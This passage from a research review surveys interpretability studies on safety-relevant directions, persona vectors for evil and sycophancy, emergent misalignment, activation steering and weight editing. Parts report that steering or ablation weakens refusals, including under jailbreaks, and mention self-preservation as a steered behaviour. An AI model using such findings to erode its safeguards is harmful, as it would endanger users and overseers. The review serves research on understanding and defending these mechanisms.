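Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, which would make them good directions for learning in general. The results from this model only partly support that conclusion. The top half preserved 60% of the gain in maths, compared with 50% for a random half, and 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% to 25%. Its advantage was therefore 10 percentage points for maths and 27 to 31 for harmfulness, a difference that rounding alone can't explain. In Llama 3.2 1B, the top half had about the same advantage for maths (9 to 13 points) as for harmfulness (11 to 13), which fits their conclusion better.

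They also trained models on maths problems mixed with harmful answers, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay inside the subspace. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. If the removed part had been responsible only for the harm, the models should have kept their maths accuracy.

Perhaps safety lies in some other subspace. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different training changes:

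overlap = ‖QᵥᵀQ_w‖² / min(kᵥ, k_w),

where Qᵥ and Q_w hold the main directions of two changes, and kᵥ and k_w are the numbers of directions. Two random subspaces overlap on average by the larger of kᵥ and k_w divided by the number of dimensions. With 100 and 200 directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the chance overlap is therefore 0.2.

All the training changes overlapped more than expected by chance. The overlap between alignment and harmful training was never the largest in any layer of any model, although a shared safety subspace should make it especially large because the two push safety in opposite directions. Maths training and harmful training overlapped more, perhaps partly because both started from the same aligned model and followed the same recipe.

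Activations gave a similar result, with two sets of harmful prompts not always overlapping more with each other than with maths prompts. Greater separation between safe and harmful representations isn't always better for safety. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that both too little and too much separation made models less robust.

These comparisons could easily miss a mechanism that occupies only one direction, because sharing one more direction raises the overlap between two 500-direction subspaces by only 0.002. Ponkshe and colleagues have good evidence that training for safety and training for other abilities change many of the same directions, but much less evidence that no single direction controls a safety-relevant behaviour.

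### Helpfulness and harmlessness in reward models

A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train a language model. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models. Some learned to prefer helpful answers, some harmless ones, and some both. The researchers counted a neuron as belonging to a goal if its average activity on the data for that goal was in the top 10%.

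The helpfulness and harmlessness neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. This baseline doesn't account for neurons that are highly active on any text. The reward models in each comparison started from the same language model, so many of the shared neurons may have been highly active before either kind of training. Comparing them with the most active neurons in the original model would show how much of the overlap is new.

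Tanwar and Atanasova then ablated three groups of neurons in the models trained for both goals.

| Neurons set to zero | Change on harmlessness tasks (points) | Change on helpfulness tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both goals | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared neurons were the most important. Removing them harmed performance on both kinds of task, while removing the neurons unique to one goal had little effect on either.

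In models trained for a single goal, removing that goal's neurons seemed to improve performance on the opposite goal. Tanwar and Atanasova take this to mean that the neurons suppress the opposite goal. A simpler explanation is that removing them weakened the models' preferences in general. When the models had to choose between two answers, nearly every score moved towards 50%, the score expected from guessing, whether it had started above or below. For example, the harmlessness models' accuracy fell from 99% to 71% on requests that a model should refuse, and rose from 6% to 33% on requests that only sound dangerous. A model that refuses everything will improve on the second kind of request if removing neurons makes its choices more random.

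Another experiment gives better evidence of conflict. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from either a helpfulness model or a harmlessness model into a model trained for both. They scored a task +1 if the two interventions changed performance in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.38 for random neurons, so the two kinds of training seem to have given the same neurons conflicting roles. On helpfulness tasks, both averages were close to zero (−0.04 for the shared neurons and +0.09 for random neurons).

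### Reasoning training that weakens safety

Training a model on maths or code can make it more willing to answer harmful requests, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, looked for the cause in individual neurons. They reworded harmful requests slightly so that models would clearly refuse them, and picked the neurons whose activity rose most. The two versions are well matched because they ask for the same harmful thing.

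Setting these neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3% on average, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.2%. Maths accuracy fell by 18.2%, compared with 7.3% for random neurons. The models could still produce coherent answers, since gibberish would not count as harmful. But the result doesn't show a special link between safety and reasoning, because removing neurons that most abilities depend on could also harm both. The ranking also favours very active neurons, so equally active neurons would be a better control than random ones, as with hubs. Testing a third ability, such as translation, would also help show whether the effect is specific to safety and reasoning.

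Yan and colleagues also measured how these neurons changed during maths training:

score = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is how much their activity shrank on harmful requests and b is how much it grew on maths problems. The score is high only if both changes are large. Across training, it correlated with the loss of safety at 0.65 on average in four models, compared with 0.06 when calculated from random neurons. The correlation varied from 0.30 to 0.89 between models. Each rests on only a few snapshots of a single training run, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate.

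Two behaviours can share neurons and still be separable. Suppose a model has two neurons, and reasoning moves their activity in the direction (0.6, 0.8) while safety moves it in the direction (0.8, −0.6). Silencing either neuron damages both behaviours. But the cosine between the directions is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so shifting the activity along one direction does not change its component along the other.

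Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, measured these directions in two Qwen2.5 models before training them on 10,000 reasoning examples. The safety direction is a model's average activity on scripted refusals minus its average activity on scripted agreements. The reasoning direction is its average activity on correct solutions minus its average activity on wrong ones. After the training, the 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

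The two directions overlapped little, with a mean absolute cosine of about 0.13. That is still well above chance, since random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02. The cosine was negative from the middle layers on, so moving towards better reasoning also meant moving slightly away from refusal. However, the correct solutions came from reference answers and the wrong ones from the model itself, so the "reasoning" direction may partly reflect a difference in writing style.

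Requests on which the activity moved further from refusal also tended to get more harmful answers, with rank correlations of 0.48 in the smaller model and 0.28 in the larger. When Zhu and colleagues penalised movement along the safety direction during training, the rate of harmful answers returned to about its original level. The effect of the penalty is stronger evidence than the cosine that the direction matters.

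Zhu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the models' activity whether a request was harmful and whether the model would refuse it. After the reasoning training, the harm probe was still 98% accurate, but the refusal probe did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. This resembles a single dissociation, in which the model still recognises harm but loses the decision to refuse. The claim that the model no longer acts on what it recognises goes too far, because the trained models still left about 75% to 80% of the harmful requests unfulfilled. The models may also have started to decide later, while writing out their reasoning, where the probe might miss it.

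Zhu and colleagues found no clear case of the effect in a Gemma model, a Ministral model or the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, or when they trained the smallest Qwen model on a different set of maths problems. Entanglement between reasoning and safety may therefore depend on the model and its training data.

### Traits that follow a single direction

Researchers have had more success in finding single directions for traits of character. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) identified directions for three of them: evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a persona vector is a difference between two averages:

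v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

To get the two averages, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to suppress it. Both sets of answers require reading and writing, so subtracting one average from the other should cancel most of the activity for those abilities. A search for the neurons or weights with the highest importance scores doesn't include this subtraction, which may be one reason safety regions contain so much that the model also uses for ordinary requests.

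According to *Persona vectors*, researchers can use these directions to monitor a model's character while people use it and to predict how training will change it. The Decoder reported that the Anthropic researchers tested them on models including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for features responsible for this change. Feature 10, which they named the "toxic persona", pushed the original model most strongly towards misalignment.

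They had several kinds of evidence for the feature's name. In the training data, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among attempts to get around a model's safeguards, it was most active on those that try to change the model's idea of who the assistant is. They also examined what the model wrote when they artificially activated the feature. This evidence suggests that the feature represents a kind of character, not just a topic such as violence.

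Later work supports both findings. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open-weight models. Misaligned training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Activating a single feature in an aligned model could misalign as many as 62% of its answers, and features could also be used to return misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. Anthropic has also linked assistant-like behaviour in several open-weight models to one direction, the "Assistant Axis".

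There is some evidence that emergent misalignment shows the convergence that safety regions lack. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anna Soligo and others, which found that models with this misalignment converge on a common direction.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls persona vectors "gateway features" because changing one alters behaviour in almost every context. Training on insecure code may shift a model along the "evil" vector because that lowers the training error faster than learning only to write insecure code. But a gateway feature isn't necessarily a general-purpose component, since changing a model's character everywhere could still leave its arithmetic and grammar intact.

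These results are compatible with the failure to find a safety region. A direction can involve thousands of neurons that also have other functions, and a trait is not the whole process of reading, judging and refusing a request. Ponkshe and colleagues also cite evidence that several directions govern refusal. The experiments with persona features show that one direction can be enough to produce a trait, but they do not rule out other sources.

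A single direction may also combine several kinds of behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted the answers used to derive the "evil" vector by a psychologist's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare, so the vector mostly represents the other two. A monitor based on it might therefore be less likely to detect harm done in the name of an ideal.

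## Steering activations and measuring the side effects

Researchers steer a model by changing its internal activations while it runs, usually by adding a direction such as a persona vector. The weights stay the same, so researchers can strengthen, weaken or stop the steering at any time. But every later component reads the altered residual stream, so a change meant for one behaviour may affect many others.

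### How to build and add a steering vector

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studied a common method called contrastive activation addition. It has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers to the same question, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. For sycophancy, one answer agrees with the user's opinion and the other contradicts it.
2. Run the model on both answers and record the residual stream at one layer, h⁺ for the first answer and h⁻ for the second.
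3. Average the differences over all N pairs: v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻).
4. When the model answers a new question, add a multiple of this vector at the same layer: x′ = x + αv.

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. The best layer depends on the model. It was between a third and halfway through the layers in three of Raj's four models, and about two-thirds of the way through in Qwen2.5.

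Steering can damage an unrelated ability. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, sycophancy lies along the direction (1, 0), and arithmetic depends on how far the stream extends along (0.6, 0.8). If the stream is at (2, 4), the value for sycophancy is 2 and the value for arithmetic is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. To reduce sycophancy, a researcher subtracts 5 from the first number, which moves the stream to (−3, 4). The value for arithmetic also falls, to 1.4, because the two directions are not perpendicular.

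The researcher could first remove the sycophancy direction's overlap with the arithmetic direction, which leaves (0.8, −0.6) after rescaling. Subtracting five times this vector moves the stream to (−2, 7). The value for arithmetic is still 4.4, and sycophancy falls by 4 instead of 5. This protects arithmetic only at the layer where the researcher steers, because later layers may mix the two directions again, though it seems to take little extra work.

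### General, control and robust specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three things that steering should leave alone:

- General specificity: the model still writes fluently and does unrelated tasks as well as before.
- Control specificity: behaviour closely related to the target doesn't change.
- Robust specificity: the related behaviour also holds up on unusual inputs, including ones designed to make it fail.

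They tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One target was overrefusal, which is refusing harmless requests that sound harmful. The related behaviour was refusing harmful requests. To test robustness, they added jailbreaks, text designed to get round a model's safeguards, to the harmful requests.

Steering generally made the models more willing to answer the harmless requests. Only one method, in one model, significantly reduced fluency or scores on tests of knowledge and maths. Safety on plainly worded harmful requests mostly held, falling by at most 10 percentage points. But safety on the disguised requests fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 5 to 30 points. A developer who checked only the first two kinds of specificity would have missed this.

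Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in the activations of one Qwen model. Disguised harmful requests produced activity close to that of harmless requests, so a direction that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also acts on the disguised ones. One of the five methods removed the overlap between the directions for overrefusal and genuine refusal, much as in the arithmetic example, but safety on disguised requests still fell by 9 to 25 points.

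The researchers also steered models toward trusting a supplied text when it contradicts what the models learned in training. The steered models could still answer from memory when they had no text, but irrelevant text misled them more often.

These comparisons were with the unsteered model. They show that steering weakened the safeguards, but not whether the effect depended on the particular direction or whether any disturbance of the same strength would have caused it.

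### Whether the effect belongs to the concept

Researchers compare the steering vector with control directions that shouldn't carry the concept. These controls differ in what they hold fixed, as do null models in brain mapping.

Steering with a random direction of the same length shows what a change of that size does to the behaviour. Researchers also shuffle the labels by swapping the two answers in about half of the pairs, chosen at random, and then repeat the whole procedure. This keeps the same examples but breaks their link with the concept.

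Two directions of equal length can still disturb a model by very different amounts, because the model may be sensitive to one and hardly react to the other. In the third control, researchers therefore adjust the strength of a random direction until it disturbs predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does. They measure the disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

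KL = Σ p log(p / q),

where p is the normal probability of each possible next token, q is its probability after the change, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if the predictions stay the same.

Raj used all three controls on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for staying in operation. Steering shifted the probability of the chosen answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction across 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength. Raj compared each combination with 20 control directions of each kind.

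| Control | Average shift | Combinations where steering beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, equal disturbance on unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 84% |

The average shifts are less impressive than they look, because a shuffled direction is as likely to point away from the concept as towards it. Its gains and losses cancel out even if it carries a lot of the concept. The last column is more informative, and it gives strong evidence that the learned directions matter, since a steering vector no better than the controls would pass that threshold only about 5% to 10% of the time. However, Raj chose each layer and strength to suit the learned direction, which gave it some advantage.

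Shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat, and Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) help explain why in *SteerCheck*. They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and compared the steering vector with 320 directions from each of three families: random directions, directions from shuffled labels, and random mixtures of the eight main directions along which the model's activity varies. All were matched for how much they disturbed the model on unrelated prompts.

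The random directions were almost at right angles to the steering vector (their cosines with it had a standard deviation of 0.014), so outperforming them shows only that the vector works better than nearly unrelated directions. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73% of the vector's effect. The random directions produced 26% of it on average, so part of the apparent reduction in sycophancy may have come from disturbing the model in any direction.

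Shuffled directions have the opposite problem. Suppose the difference between the two answers were the same vector in every pair. Swapping some of the pairs would make the average shorter or reverse it, but after rescaling it would lie along exactly the same line as the original. Luo and colleagues estimate the typical size of the cosine between shuffled and original directions as

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

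where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the direction of the average difference, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. In this experiment A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58, and a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5. Adding more pairs doesn't solve the problem. The more consistently the pairs point in one direction, the more of the concept this control retains.

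The main test in *SteerCheck* required the vector to beat all three families of directions (random, mixed and shuffled) on two measures, its average effect and its effect on the questions where it worked worst. It failed on both. Its average effect was larger than that of every random direction and every mixture, but four of the 320 shuffled directions did better, too many for the strict significance level. All four were close to the original vector, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. The vector beat none of the families on the second measure.

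Luo and colleagues describe this as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence that the effect is unspecific, because they don't know how often the second measure would detect a real effect. A vector for switching from English to French did pass the test in two models, but none of the passes remained under a slightly weaker assumption about the shuffling.

*SteerCheck* conflicts less with Raj's results than it seems to. Only about 1% of the shuffled directions did better than its vector, so by Raj's criterion the vector would have beaten them. Both studies show that the learned direction has far more effect than an arbitrary one, but not that it is the only direction that works. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding a random direction at right angles to a steering vector hardly changed its effect on formality, politeness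 and sentiment, with average differences of about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations in two models.

A vector can also beat every control and still be mislabeled. Luo and colleagues tested their vectors for reducing sycophancy on 64 facts, with the user stating the wrong answer in one version of each and the right answer in the other. Across the four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, the vectors always helped when the user was wrong, but in three they made the model do worse when the user was right. The vectors seem to have made the models disagree with users in general rather than made them more truthful.

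Answer format can cause a similar confusion. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering beat random directions of equal length by an average of 4.9 standard deviations when the answers had their original labels. When the researchers reversed the labels, the average advantage disappeared, although it was still large when the models answered directly. So the vectors probably controlled some of the choice of label rather than the meaning of the answer.

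### How much else changes

Even a vector that carries the right concept may cost too much. Raj therefore set a limit on the damage before choosing a strength. The accuracy change on each of three multiple-choice tests, of knowledge, science and common sense, had to satisfy

lower confidence bound ≥ −ε,

where ε was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Among the strengths that met this condition, Raj chose the one with the largest effect on the behaviour and then tested it on new questions.

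At the 1-point limit, no steering was the best choice in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 still worked within the limit on the new questions. At the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 did. The confidence bounds are strict, so some of the failures at 1 point may reflect small samples more than real damage.

These limits protected only what the three tests measured. With the settings chosen at the 3-point limit, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%. The maths figure is rough because each setting was tested on only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 settings.

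Steering also worked less well when the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers. It raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering either towards or away from hallucination (making things up) slightly increased it.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured a much wider range of side effects. They tested 23 methods of making a model bring a given concept into its answers, including ordinary prompting and retraining, on two Gemma 2 models. Their eleven measures of side effects covered fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, language understanding, maths, following instructions, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. They expressed each loss as a share of the measure's full range and averaged the results.

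No activation method made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did without causing more side effects. The table shows three of the methods in the smaller model, with every quantity scored from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Trained steering at every layer (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
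| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The simple difference of means was worse than prompting in every column. A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer at each token, expressed the concept more strongly but made the answers much less relevant.

The average gives all eleven measures equal weight, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In at least 99.8% of these sets, no method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When the weights favoured just a few measures, this was true in 89% to 92% of sets.

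The task suits prompting, however, because a prompt can include the concept's name. A developer may instead want to change a tendency that instructions don't reliably control. Steering also lets the developer adjust the strength more finely. The result is good evidence against assuming that steering is the gentler method, but it comes from two fairly small models of one family.

Some side effects were improvements. In the smaller model, weak steering towards certain concepts raised scores on the knowledge test, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Disturbing the model should have about the same effect in either direction, so the steering direction probably overlapped with something the model needed for the test, as in the arithmetic example.

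### Weighting directions by their cost

When researchers add a vector, they implicitly treat a change in any direction as equally harmful. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, give each direction its own cost. Let h be the original activity and x the steered activity. For another feature with direction f, steering changes its value by fᵀ(x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over all the features gives the damage:

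J = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h),

where Σ is a matrix, the average of f fᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues replace f with the model's activity on ordinary text. Directions in which that activity is usually large then become expensive to change.

Their method, COAST, looks for the x with the least damage that meets two conditions:

‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = c.

The first condition keeps the length of the activity fixed (after rescaling it to 1). The second sets how closely the activity must align with the target direction d. COAST first rotates h straight towards d until it reaches the required alignment, then moves x in small steps that reduce the damage while keeping both conditions true.

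Suppose the stream has three numbers, d is (1, 0, 0), h is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the required alignment is 0.6. Changing the second number does nine times as much damage as an equal change to either of the others. Rotating h straight towards d gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and a damage of 0.515. The best solution is about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56), with a damage of 0.425. It is slightly further from h but barely changes the second number.

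Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models to comply with harmful requests and measuring the side effects. At the same rate of compliance, COAST kept accuracy on standard tests up to 20% higher than plain vector addition did. But plain addition also changes the length of the activation vector, so Slerp, which rotates the vector without the cost weights, is a fairer comparison.

| Model | Compliance, Slerp | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
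|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.67% | 52.13% | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.68% | 54.76% | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.64% | 6.93% | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.28% | 19.48% | 71.88% | 72.17% |

The differences are small and don't all favour COAST, so most of its advantage over plain addition seems to come from rotating the activity without changing its length. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST sometimes performs worse because its steps are too large, which finer tuning could correct.

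They also found that accuracy fell as J rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six tests in the Qwen model. This is weak support for the weights, because they varied the steering strength. Stronger steering increases J and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the size of the change would show a similar correlation.

The choice of Σ may also cause safety problems. A feature that is important but rarely active in ordinary text, such as one that detects dangerous requests, could get a low weight, and COAST would then do little to avoid disturbing it. Nguyen and colleagues allow for other weights, so a developer could give such features extra protection if someone had already found them.

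### Forecasting side effects

Nobody can test every behaviour after every change, so it would help to know in advance which ones to check. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) first measured the side effects in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Their table, like the one for lesions and tasks, has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each of 67 measured behaviours. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4.

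Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically reliable side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical reliable effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Steering towards many different behaviours made the answers either more elaborate or more terse, and this one pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the table. A long list of side effects may therefore largely reflect one shared change.

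The cosine between two steering vectors predicts side effects poorly, although a low value is often assumed to mean little interference. Ong and colleagues found that cosines and related measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A low cosine with the refusal direction did not indicate that steering would leave refusal unchanged. Raj found a similarly weak link, with a rank correlation of 0.29 between the cosine and the effect of steering one behaviour on another.

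Making the vectors orthogonal, so that their cosine is zero, doesn't reliably help either. Ong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim in which personality traits still interfered with each other after the researchers made the vectors orthogonal. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends making vectors orthogonal but acknowledges that some interference remains. Its examples of warmth and sycophancy were hard to separate, partly because few answers were warm but not sycophantic.

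*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with nearly orthogonal vectors and independent control of five personality traits. It derives each new vector while accounting for the changes that earlier vectors have made. Nearly orthogonal vectors wouldn't by themselves establish independent control, because later layers also affect the output.

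Suppose behaviours A and B lie along the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the layers after the steering turn a change of (a, b) into (a, 0.5a + b). Steering A by 1 then produces (1, 0.5), which also raises B by 0.5, while steering B by 1 produces (0, 1) and doesn't change A. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same whether A is compared with B or B with A. In the real models, the two effects sometimes even had opposite signs, as happened in 18% to 26% of pairs with reliable effects both ways. In the smallest model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

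Ong and colleagues built their forecast around this idea:

predicted effect of steering i on j = rⱼᵀ(Wvᵢ).

Here vᵢ is the steering vector, and W is a matrix that estimates how a change at the steered layer affects activations a few layers later. The probe rⱼ is a direction at that later layer that indicates how strongly behaviour j is present. They learned W and the probes from text the model wrote without steering, so they could make the forecast before steering anything.

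Among the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The predicted and measured rankings of the side effects correlated at only 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 when plain cosines were used for the prediction. Measurements repeated on different prompts correlated at 0.79 to 0.91, so a better method could predict much more.

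The size of a side effect depended mostly on the behaviour it affected. Some behaviours shifted no matter what the researchers steered, and ranking behaviours by how much they generally shifted identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did. A developer could use past measurements to choose which behaviours to test, and the forecast to judge whether each is likely to increase or decrease.

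## Editing weights while protecting other abilities

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so a developer who wants a lasting change has to edit them. The obvious plan is to find the weights that store a fact or ability and change only those.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Causal tracing is a common way to find where a model stores a fact. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". She then restores the original activity at one token and a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is

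(P_restored − P_noised) / (P_original − P_noised),

where each P is the probability of the right answer. If the probability is normally 0.9, falls to 0.1 with the noise and returns to 0.5 after the restoration, the effect is 0.5.

On average, MLP blocks in the early and middle layers had the largest effects, so the editing method ROME rewrites a weight matrix in one of those blocks. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They took 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, tried to replace each with a falsehood at nine layers, and measured how much the probability of the false answer rose.

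At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (r = −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for causal tracing to predict. Success varied more when they tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, but tracing still never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

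A likely explanation is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can outweigh what another layer contributes. Suppose layers 15 to 18 together add 4 points to the score for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 points to "Rome" will change the answer, although the original fact is still in place. Tracing may therefore correctly identify where the model retrieves a fact but poorly predict where an edit will work. A successful edit also doesn't confirm that researchers have found where the model stores the fact.

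Later work suggests tracing is useful for finding a broad region but not a particular layer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that edits worked best in early and middle MLP blocks at the last token of the subject, roughly the location tracing had identified. The two ranges of layers didn't match exactly, so they chose which layers to edit by testing them. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to the layers chosen by tracing succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for edits to the last three layers.

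Editing the layers where tracing effects are strongest can even be harmful. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports that in two Llama models, tracing effects at the subject peaked in the lowest layers, but edits there badly damaged general abilities. Localisation has worked better when tracing was combined with other evidence. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combined it with tests on the weights, in models that process both images and text. The layers it identified were important for making a model forget particular people without forgetting much else.

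### Null-space editing

ROME and similar methods treat the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a lookup table. The activations of the block's neurons at the subject's last token form a key, k, and the matrix returns a value, v = Wk, which carries the fact. To make the key k₁ return a new value v₁, the simplest update is

Δ = (v₁ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁).

This update also changes the value for any other key k₀ by (v₁ − Wk₁)(k₁ᵀk₀) / (k₁ᵀk₁). The change is zero only if the two keys are perpendicular.

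Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed restricting the update to directions that the protected facts don't use. They collect the keys of those facts in a matrix K₀ and compute a projection P for which PK₀ = 0. Replacing Δ with ΔP then gives

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀,

so the protected keys return the same values as before. The directions that remain available for editing form the null space.

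Suppose each key is two numbers and each value is one number, with W = (2, 1). The protected key is (1, 0), and we want to raise the value for the key (0.6, 0.8) from 2 to 7. The ordinary update is (3, 4). The null-space update can change only the second number of W, so it must be (0, 6.25).

| Input | Key | Value before | After the ordinary edit | After the null-space edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
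| Protected | (1, 0) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Fact to change | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Not protected | (0, 1) | 1 | 5 | 7.25 |

Both edits produce the new fact, but only the null-space edit preserves the protected one. However, it changes the output for the unprotected input more than the ordinary edit does, because it has to make a larger change in the one direction still available. Protecting more keys doesn't fully solve this problem, because if the protected keys spanned every direction, P would be zero and no edit would be possible.

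Fang and colleagues build the protected set from 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts. They treat a direction as free if the keys for these facts have almost no component along it, so the protection is not quite exact even for the sampled facts. Because the sample consists of facts, the algebra does not protect abilities such as refusing a harmful request if they depend on other keys.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, an earlier method. The researchers also tested neighbouring facts, such as which country Marseille is in when the edit was about Paris. The score on these fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, a large loss, though MEMIT's score was lower still at 51.6%. On a second dataset, with questions less closely related to the edits, the score didn't fall.

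Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced these results and then tested up to 10,000 edits. After 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only about half the time, no better than chance. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up, but that wouldn't easily explain why GPT-J had recovered to 97.8% after 10,000 edits. They leave open whether the recovery was an artefact of the evaluation.

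General abilities suffered too. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, the exam in many subjects, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its score also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful. GPT-J declined much less. In two newer models, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3, the edits mostly failed from the start. They may have failed in Gemma because it rescales an MLP block's output before adding it to the stream, which the method doesn't allow for.

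### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Editing replaces one fact with another, whereas unlearning is meant to remove a whole body of knowledge, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer trains the model further with a forget set of texts about the hazardous subject and usually a retain set of other texts. Gradient ascent raises the model's prediction error on the forget set, while representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) corrupts the internal activity those texts produce. Training on the retain set is meant to limit the damage to the model's other knowledge and abilities.

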